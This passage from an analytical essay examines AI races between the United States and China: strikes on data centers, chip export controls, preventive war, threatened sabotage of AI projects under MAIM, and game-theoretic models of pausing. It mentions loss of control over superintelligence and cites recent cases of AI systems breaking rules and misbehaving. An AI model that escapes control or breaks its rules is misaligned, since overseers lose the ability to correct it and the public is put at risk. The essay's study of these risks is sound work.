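| Trained that AI before the war and has no further part in it | No |
| Belongs to a company with a Pentagon contract but serves only civilians | No |
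| Stores staff records for park rangers whom the army employs | No |
| Might have a military use, but the attacker doesn't know | The attacker must presume that it is civilian |

The last row is a serious problem for Iran's stated reason, because an attacker has to identify a target before attacking and can't use the attack to do it. Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude more cautiously that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no current or planned military use, but that the public evidence can't settle whether they had any.

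A building that serves both soldiers and civilians is harder to judge. The United States and Israel hold that any qualifying military use makes the whole building a target, and that an attacker doesn't have to weigh the damage to civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must weigh that damage and look for less destructive methods, such as disabling particular servers by hacking. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, for instance if a hospital loses access to its records, but doesn't have to consider customers being unable to check their bank balances.

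The broader view could be used against the United States, which has more data centers than any other country. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin trace the expanding list of acceptable dual-use targets largely to American practice, starting with the bombing of Iraq's bridges and electricity system in 1991. An enemy could quote the Pentagon's manual to justify an attack on an American data center. The Intercept asked legal scholars about a data center in Indiana where Amazon's chips helped build Anthropic's Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos of Harvard Law School said the site could become a target if it was still training a model that the military was using in its operations.

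Armies could make the distinction easier by keeping their computing separate. South Korea has its own defense data center, so a North Korean attack in 2017 didn't affect civilian services. Microsoft reserves some data centers in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon. Separation protects civilians and, in Jervis's terms, lets a rival see that the civilian data centers are harmless. But Israel argues that it couldn't match the big companies' chips by itself. Governments also don't like to publish the addresses of their military computers, because a rival reassured by the list in peacetime could use it to choose targets in a war.

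### Commercial AI in the armed forces

The American military depends heavily on commercial suppliers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and Amazon hosts Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. In the war against Iran, AI-assisted systems reportedly helped identify and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds*. News organizations also reported that the military used Claude, which people know mainly as an office assistant, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.

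China pursues the same kind of connection through military–civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015 to move technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and found that most of the Chinese military's suppliers were private technology companies, not state-owned arms makers. Only 8 percent were on American export control or sanctions lists.

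American officials often describe fusion as if any Chinese company must hand over whatever the army wants. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, who study the Chinese military, argued in 2021 that this overstates how well the policy works, since private companies still face secrecy rules and competition from entrenched state firms. But a Chinese company would find it difficult to refuse a direct request, and much harder to refuse in public. American companies are freer to refuse, but Chinese officials may not see much difference, because the Pentagon benefits just as much when a company supplies it voluntarily.

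Neither government publishes how much of its country's computing power the armed forces use. The share is probably small, but that doesn't reassure a rival much. A data center that spends 99 percent of its time on customer service could still switch to military work in a crisis, and a careful defense planner has to consider that possibility too.

### Chip controls as action and reaction

Export controls are the clearest case of a government acting on the third step of the argument. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China, citing military uses such as weapons design. Officials doubted they could keep chips sold to civilian buyers out of military hands, so they restricted those sales too.

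China responded with restrictions of its own. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, and began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls again, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. In the fall of 2025, Washington extended its restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi then met, and each side suspended its latest measures for a year, which suggests that the two countries can reverse an escalation when it is hurting both of them.

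The controls have limited the number of chips China can get. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI's estimates that China is far behind in computing power are further evidence, though China would have trailed to some extent without the controls.

Evidence also suggests that the controls have strengthened China's drive for self-reliance. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia now have to help Huawei improve, and in 2024 the government raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for the third and largest phase of its chip investment fund. But China already wanted its own chip industry, and it started the fund in 2014, eight years before the controls.

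Both effects fit into Richardson's equations. Start with k = 0.9, a = 1 and g = 10, so that each side would settle at 100. Suppose American controls make building half again as expensive for China, which raises its a to 1.5, but also double its grievance, g, to 20. The numbers are only illustrations:

| | China settles at | The United States settles at |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 100 |
| Controls, while China's costs are high | 42 | 48 |
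| Later, when China's costs are back to normal but the grievance remains | 153 | 147 |

The controls ease the rivalry while they work, then leave it worse than before. So whether they are a good idea depends a lot on how long China needs to replace the missing chips and what the United States does in the meantime. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within two years can reasonably favor controls that someone who expects it to take 15 years would oppose. Governments could also use the calmer period to reach an agreement that reduces China's grievance, so that the rivalry need not worsen when the controls stop working.

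### What might hold the spiral back

Private ownership could restrain governments. Companies want customers in many countries, and some of their staff object to military work. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its cloud. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon collapsed in a dispute over safeguards.

Neither case shows that companies have much power to stop a determined government. Israel could also use Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" but planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. A company that refuses may lose the contract to a competitor, and a company that can't see what its customer is doing may not know it has a reason to refuse.

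Attacks could give companies a stronger motive to keep civilian and military clouds separate. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, a specialist on Iran, told The New Arab that Tehran wants American technology companies to press Washington to keep their Gulf operations separate from the military. If that happened, Iran's strikes would have made the two kinds of cloud easier to tell apart. The evidence so far points more toward caution and physical protection. The British operator Pure DC paused its investments in the region after damage to a site in the UAE, and the Emirati government is considering air defenses.

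Another objection is that states won't bomb what they depend on. The Gulf strikes are a poor test of this, because American sanctions had kept Iran out of the American cloud, so it lost almost nothing when Amazon's servers burned. The United States and China have far more to lose. Companies from both countries have been building data centers in Johor, in southern Malaysia. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, a direct Chinese attack there is difficult to imagine, and diplomatic pressure is more likely, such as an attempt to deny American companies the use of their sites.

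But governments are removing some of this protection themselves. To get Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. That may keep American technology out of Chinese hands, but it also means that a Chinese attack or blockade would do less damage to China's own companies. The more neatly the world's data centers divide into American and Chinese ones, the less either side has to lose by attacking the other's. (Data centers that neutral states host or rivals own jointly would have the opposite effect.)

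The two great powers are better protected than Bahrain was, because most of their data centers are on their own territory, and a missile strike on Iowa or Inner Mongolia would risk a much larger war. That risk makes an open attack less likely but does less to prevent hacking, and a state might take greater risks to stop a rival's AI project altogether. Keeping data centers at home also doesn't reassure a rival about what they are used for. A cluster in Texas is safer from Chinese missiles than one in Abu Dhabi, but Chinese analysts would find it just as hard to tell what is going on inside. The Pentagon still has reasons to worry, since experts told Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) that American security agencies have little spare computing capacity to replace what they might lose in a war.

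Shared dependence on a few suppliers can give a government reason to protect them or to welcome their loss, depending on how much each country would lose. Both countries have relied on chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and a war there could stop production for everyone. If each country would lose 50, a government with r = 0.5 in Snidal's formula values the outcome at −50 − 0.5 × (−50) = −25, so it has a reason to keep the factories running. But if export controls had already cut China off from the best chips, it might lose only 10 while the United States still lost 50. The same formula then gives China −10 − 0.5 × (−50) = +15, so it would count the shutdown as a gain because the United States would lose so much more.

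That leaves out all the other damage from a war over Taiwan, which would be enormous, and China still buys many less advanced chips from abroad. But controls that keep the best chips from China also reduce what China would lose if nobody could have them. Building more chip factories in the United States would reduce the American loss, and with it China's relative gain, but it would also give Washington less reason to defend the factories in Taiwan.

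## Why fear of losing could lead to sabotage or war

A government that would suffer badly in a war may still start one if it expects peace to leave it even worse off. In a preventive war, one state attacks another because it fears how strong the other will become. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons.

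### A promise that a rising state can't keep

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side has an incentive to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength and resolve. Another is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal but at least one will have reason to break it later, and nobody can force it to keep its word.

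Suppose country A is about to become much stronger than country B. To avoid a war now, A promises not to use its future strength to demand more. Once it is stronger, it will have every reason to demand more, and B will have to give in. Both governments know this, so B can't rely on the promise, even if neither is especially aggressive and each understands the other perfectly. In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger, not because it expects A to invade later.

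In 1914 German leaders worried that Russia's army was growing quickly. Russia might have gained by promising not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to gamble, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

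Powell (2006) found that several kinds of commitment problem share the same mechanism, in which power shifts so far and so quickly that the side about to gain can't compensate the other in advance.

### War now or defeat later

Suppose A and B disagree over things worth 100 in total, 10 in the coming year and 90 in all later years. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and B would lose 20 from the fighting whether or not it won. Fighting now is therefore worth 100 × 0.5 − 20 = 30 to B.

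If B waits, the most A can do for it is to let it have everything for one year, which is worth 10. After that, A will concede only as much as B could get by fighting at that point:

| A's chance of winning a war from next year | Best B can get by waiting | What B gets by fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37 | 30 |
| 55% | 32.5 | 30 |
| 60% | 28 | 30 |
| 80% or more | 10 | 30 |

In Fearon's notation, B attacks if

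δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and next year, δ is the value of a benefit that arrives a year late (0.9 here), and c is B's cost of war, measured in years' worth of the stakes (2 here). If A's chance rises to 60 percent, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.02, so B fights.

Now suppose B isn't sure that AI will change anything. It thinks that with probability q, A will win a winner-take-all prize and leave B with 10. Otherwise the balance stays as it is and B gets 37. Waiting is then worth 37 − 27q, so B fights if q is above about 26 percent, which means it could attack even if it believes the prize probably doesn't exist.

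If B would lose more than 40 in a war, it would wait even if it were certain to lose the race. Nuclear weapons can prevent war in this way. But the stakes of the race include everything B might lose. A government that expects its rival to overthrow it will count its own survival among those stakes, which makes the same war seem less bad by comparison.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Such a commitment would be hard to make if adversaries were sure that the United States would both gain the advantage and use it, but more promising if they had doubts. As the example shows, an assurance doesn't need to convince B completely if it can lower B's estimate of the danger from 35 percent to 20.

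### What a rival would have to see

If each of the four steps from a head start to lasting dominance has a 70 percent chance, the overall chance is 24 percent, just below B's threshold for war. At 75 percent each, it is 32 percent, well above the threshold. These numbers are only illustrative, but a modest change in confidence could change whether B chooses war.

A foreign government can watch construction sites, chip purchases and product releases. It would find it much harder to learn what an unreleased model can do or how much of a company's research AI performs. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and a spy agency would have worse information.

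Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that an American company is close to a decisive breakthrough. The company then stops releasing its best models. The analysts would expect this 80 percent of the time if a breakthrough were close and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. Their estimate rises to 31 percent (0.08/(0.08 + 0.18)), which is enough for B to attack in the example. A government that attacked whenever it saw this sign would be wrong about the breakthrough more than two thirds of the time.

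The company's government might want to correct the mistake but have no convincing way to do it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Russia might have compromised if it had known how strong Japan was. But Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. AI creates a similar problem, because a state that proves it can break into a rival's networks also shows the rival what to repair. A state would find it even harder to prove that it has no secret model.

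Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as its actual abilities. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI might become helps leaders prepare but could also make them more willing to attack. Rendall and colleagues make the related point that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

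Some American strategists are already considering an attack. In *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026), the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes urged Washington to rehearse how and when it might intervene to stop China from reaching AGI first. At an event the following week, he listed strikes on Chinese data centers as an option but acknowledged that they could lead to full-scale war.

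Hu Xijin, the former editor of China's nationalist Global Times, responded that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland. Hu said he wanted to deter a war, according to Yam News's *US Think Tank Lists “Bombing China's AI Data Centers” as an Option* (2026). Neither man speaks for his government. Stokes also accepts that AGI may be hard to recognize when it arrives, which makes it a poor trigger for a war.

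### Taiwan

A war over AI might begin most easily in Taiwan, because China and the United States already have other reasons to fight there. China claims the island, where TSMC has its chip factories. A crisis that began with an election or a collision at sea could turn into a contest over computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make war more likely in such a crisis. The United States would have a reason to fight harder for the island if it expected future chips to decide the balance of power.

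Fearon's account of strategic territory helps explain why compromise could be difficult. If the thing in dispute is a source of power, a state that gives some of it up will be weaker in the next dispute. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A concession that affected the supply of advanced chips could raise the same fear.

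China probably couldn't capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and expertise. But it could stop production and slow American AI without striking the United States. American companies would lose the supply of new chips but could keep running the ones already installed. That loss might matter enormously if AI takes a decade to transform military power, but a war over Taiwan could come too late if AI is already improving itself rapidly in American data centers.

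### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed using the fear of attack to prevent a race. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none gains much by making the bid. (Wang's advertisement telling Trump to win the "AI war" had appeared less than two months earlier.)

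The name MAIM comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack if both can retaliate. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. The threat can therefore work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

In the earlier example, B would lose 27 if A won the prize. Suppose sabotage halves A's chance of winning, q, but B loses 2 through retaliation and lost trade. B gains from sabotage if 27 × q/2 is more than 2, which means q must be above about 15 percent. If sabotage also brings a 5 percent risk of a nuclear war in which B would lose 100, the threshold rises to about 52 percent. Sabotage is much more tempting than war, but only if B thinks it can keep sabotage from leading to war.

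Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to prevent accidental escalation by discussing which activities they would not tolerate and responding in steps. They also recommend inspections and advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics of the proposal.

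David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that automated AI research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections range from months to years. They proposed treating fully autonomous AI research as the trigger and argued that even a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

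But a state usually knows when it is attacking a power grid, while it may be harder to tell when AI research has become fully autonomous. AI companies are handing research over to their models gradually, and a company could leave a few people in charge and deny that the research was fully autonomous. Inspectors might be able to settle the dispute if the suspected state let them in.

Hidden or dispersed projects cause a similar problem. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, warned that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could surprise states. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed, but blamed the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They added that large projects are hard to hide and expensive to protect, and that a state that insisted on hardening one despite warnings would reveal its intentions. This last claim is doubtful. The United Arab Emirates is considering dispersal and underground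 buildings simply because Iran attacked nearby data centers. Once sabotage becomes a normal threat, even a state that only wants to keep its hospitals running will protect its computers.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questioned whether MAIM would deter anyone, because a state that abandons its program is certain to lose it, while one that continues loses it only if sabotage succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats can still force a state to spend money on protection or choose less dangerous research methods. That would make MAIM useful for slowing a race, though this is a smaller achievement than preventing one.

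The RAND researchers also warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defense. They compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. About five months later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Unlike Iran, China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and it has hundreds of them.

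Two of those critics have since offered alternatives. Mazarr proposed mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem resilient enough to survive an attack, which would give rivals less reason to launch one. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice on security. A protected project is safer from a mistaken attack, but it would also be harder for outsiders to stop if its owner really was trying to dominate them or was losing control of it.

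### How the dangers of a race reinforce one another

The threat of war can also make the other dangers of a race worse. In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe how a state's fear of domination can increase the risks of both war and loss of control. A state that expects to fall behind has reason to move faster, test less and keep its work secret. Secrecy makes rivals more suspicious, and makes it harder for them to cooperate on safety research and for the public to learn about the risks.

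Military AI could give leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weakening state might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised not to do this, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of the launch process, is a worrying precedent. An adversary might manipulate such a system, or its designers might have built their own mistaken assumptions into it. A state could also enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already compromised its computers.

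These dangers are difficult to reduce all at once. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence brings a significant risk of great-power war unless rivals don't know about the project, don't understand the stakes, or believe they can still win. The last condition requires a close contest. But in Armstrong's model, developers give up the most safety when bitter rivals are closely matched. A large lead lets the leader be more cautious, but it also gives rivals more reason to attack.

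Rendall and colleagues draw on nuclear history, earlier research, surveys of AI researchers and recent cases of AI systems breaking rules. They don't present a new experiment or a model of how likely war is. Their evidence is stronger on loss of control than on preventive war, because researchers can study misbehavior in existing AI systems but have to judge the risk of preventive war from other technologies. They acknowledge that it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity."

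### Reasons to doubt that a strike will come

RAND researchers share much of that doubt. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept both findings.

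The finding about monopolies fits Fearon's framework, because a state that already has AGI may be able to fight with smaller losses and has an advantage to lose. Israel, the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and let the Soviet Union end it. It also considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964 but decided not to. If Burdette and Demelash are right, an American government that sees its lead slipping could be at least as dangerous as a Chinese government that has fallen behind.

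States have rarely attacked each other only to stop a technological advance. The clearest cases involve nuclear weapons programs, and the targets did not yet have a bomb. An AI project is a less obvious threat than a bomb program because most of its uses are civilian, and the country most worth attacking over AI could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Fearon himself doubts that AI will overcome nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders might act even on an unjustified fear of losing their deterrent. They also cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when US leaders accepted a risk of nuclear war. However, the Soviet missiles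 in Cuba were visible weapons rather than software that might become dangerous.

The gains from AI may also come too gradually to provoke an attack. Lawfare argues that weapons technology has always spread quickly to other countries able to build it, and that AI will spread even faster. In the earlier example, B attacks if A's chance of winning a war jumps from 50 to 90 percent in one year. If the change is spread over ten years, at four points a year, B never attacks, because A can make up for B's loss each year with concessions. At the start, A can do this only if its chance of winning rises by no more than about eight points a year.

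The balance of power may never shift that fast if armies adopt AI as slowly as Ding expects. But if Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is right and military power soon follows, A could pass the limit before the two governments agree on what to negotiate about.

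## When restraint serves a state's own interest

A government that fears losing a race can attack its rival, or it can propose that neither build superintelligence until someone knows how to control it. A common objection is that the deal would collapse because each side would gain by cheating. Whether that is right depends on which of two simple games the governments are playing.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

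In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a state that has the only weapons can take 2 from the other:

| | B doesn't build | B builds |
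|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A builds** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B doesn't build, A gains 1 by building. If B builds, A loses 1 if it also builds and 2 if it doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both build and each loses 1. Promises not to build don't help, because each state would do better by breaking its promise.

The stag hunt takes its name from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The LessWrong post's example is the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either side could retaliate after an attack, but striking first would destroy some of the enemy's weapons:

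| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A should refrain if B refrains, but does slightly better by striking if B strikes. Mutual restraint and mutual strikes are therefore both equilibria, though both sides prefer peace. With these numbers, A should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too.

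In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty works only if the threatened penalty for cheating outweighs the gain. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if the other is complying, so the treaty mainly has to give each side a way to see that the other is complying.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI is a stag hunt, partly because one person's use of a model doesn't stop others from using it. But a government might want to be first to have a model even if everyone could use it later. AI is a stag hunt only if a government would rather hold back than race when its rival is holding back.

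*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) turns that test into a formula. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that gets it first and 20 to the other. Two equally careful countries each have a 50 percent chance of coming first. If one accelerates, its chance rises to 70 percent, for an expected gain of 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. But accelerating also causes each country an expected harm of c, through accidents, misuse or war. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16 and a stag hunt if it is above 16.

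This model makes the strong assumption that one country's acceleration exposes both countries to the full danger. Under that assumption, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to, however large c is. But if a second reckless project would add to the danger, a country might have reason to be careful even when its rival isn't.

### Is superintelligence a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and care most about survival. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that can defeat a superpower's army could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control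 of the system. And the few people commanding it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier.

On this account, even winning is so dangerous that a state would rather nobody raced. These are Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

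State A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that state B will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

That conclusion depends on mutual restraint being worth 10. If it were worth 3, A would need to be more than 50 percent confident. Another of the paper's examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If American officials consider those outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. To stop, they would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build it.

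The harm from concentrated power may also influence leaders less than Katzke and Futerman expect. Concentrated power would harm the country, but the president or general who would hold it may not see it as harmful.

A superintelligence project may also be hard to recognize. Katzke and Futerman concede that governments probably can't control military AI in general, because it looks too much like civilian AI. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out, since it would need the largest data centers and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. But companies already sell each new model to ordinary customers while using it to develop the next. A government could get very close to superintelligence this way while truthfully saying that it was improving commercial products.

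*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two advocates of racing who doubt that any deal could last. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so "breakout" from a deal would be too tempting. Hunter Ash argues that building superintelligence, unlike building nuclear weapons, is the same act as "firing" it. Ash thinks the loser would have no chance to retaliate, so restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%."

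The post's reply to Ash is a short calculation. Let winning be worth W, losing control cost D, and the chance of losing control be q. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, compared with zero for holding back. Restraint is therefore the better choice if

q > W/(W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. It reaches 50 percent only if the harm and the benefit are equal.

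The harm a state suffers by losing the race doesn't appear in this formula. The post's author correctly concludes that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear does affect how much a government must trust its rival. Take W = 1, D = 9 and q = 20 percent. If the harm from losing is 1, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. If the harm is 5, the threshold rises to 71 percent. Ash is also right that nobody could retaliate after the fact, so each side has to find out what the other is doing while there is still time to respond.

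In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND's Root (2026) starts with a gloomier contest, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. New "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI.

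### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a pause would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and five quantities determine what they should do:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
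- **Cost of lost control (C):** both states get −C, whichever of them caused the disaster.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** the higher it is, the less a lead in capability decides the outcome.
- **Safety level (s):** 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

As in Armstrong's model, safety costs speed. If both states choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is

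P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

If the leader races while its rival pauses, its chance rises to

P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ

If it pauses while its rival races, e^(−B) becomes e^B. Racing is in effect worth an extra 0.15 of capability.

If the states are evenly matched, each has a 50 percent chance of winning when they choose the same policy. With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing against a rival that pauses raises that chance to about 82 percent. With σ = 0.2, the chance rises to only 68 percent.

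Now let σ = 0.1 and W = 1. If its rival pauses, a state can expect:

- **Pause:** 0.5
- **Race:** 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.695 − 0.1226C

Pausing is better if C is above 1.6. If its rival races, the state can expect:

- **Pause:** 0.182 − 0.1226C
- **Race:** 0.425 − 0.15C

Pausing is then better only if C is above 8.9.

At W = 1, defeat is worth zero, so C = 1.6 means that losing control is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between victory and defeat. An official who would rather lose control than be defeated has a C below zero. At the other extreme, the physicist Arthur Compton said of the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

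Less certainty about who will win makes pausing easier, and so does a smaller winner's advantage:

| Two level states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

W is what a state gains by overtaking its rival. If the loser can expect a decent share of the benefits, W is smaller, and a state has less reason to accept the danger of cutting corners to finish first. Someone who doubts that AI will bring lasting dominance should therefore find a pause more attractive, even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

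### The four regions

Comparing both states' choices gives four regions. The formulas in the appendix to Roussel and colleagues' paper put their boundaries at these values of C when W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 2.8 | below 1.4 |
| Trust game | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none |
| Leader pauses, follower races | none | none | 1.4 to 3.6 |
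| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 4.3 | above 3.6 |

When both states race, each fears the other's victory more than a 15 percent chance of disaster. The trust game is a stag hunt, and the trust a state needs before it should pause depends heavily on C. With no lead, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will when C = 2, but at least 20 percent sure is enough when C = 5.

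A leader can be willing to pause alone because it may still win. With a lead of 0.2, it would win 88 percent of the time if both states raced. If it pauses and the follower keeps racing, it wins 62 percent of the time. The follower has a strong reason to race, since racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Even so, the leader's pause cuts the chance of disaster from 15 percent to under 6, because the more careful state will probably finish first.

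Both states can pause even when the follower isn't very afraid. With a lead of 0.1 and C above 4.3, the leader will pause whatever the follower does. If the follower can tell how worried the leader is, it will pause too, without a treaty, because it would rather pause than race alone.

### Weak points in the model

These results depend heavily on the 15 percent risk, which has little evidence behind it. Roussel and colleagues note that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but that between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave outcomes that severe at least a 10 percent chance. They chose 15 percent as a reasonable figure for catastrophes in general. But those AI researchers were estimating the total danger from advanced AI, while the figure in the model should include only the danger that racing adds. That could be much smaller if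 careful development would also be dangerous.

The model also assumes that taking on 15 points of risk always yields 0.15 of capability. If racing gave the same boost with only a 5 percent risk, a state should join an equally capable rival in pausing only if C were above 6.8, rather than 1.6.

The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is also unusually attractive, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without risk or any loss from the delay. A real pause might last for decades, and engineers might never learn how to make such a system safe. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their model, so σ actually measures luck.

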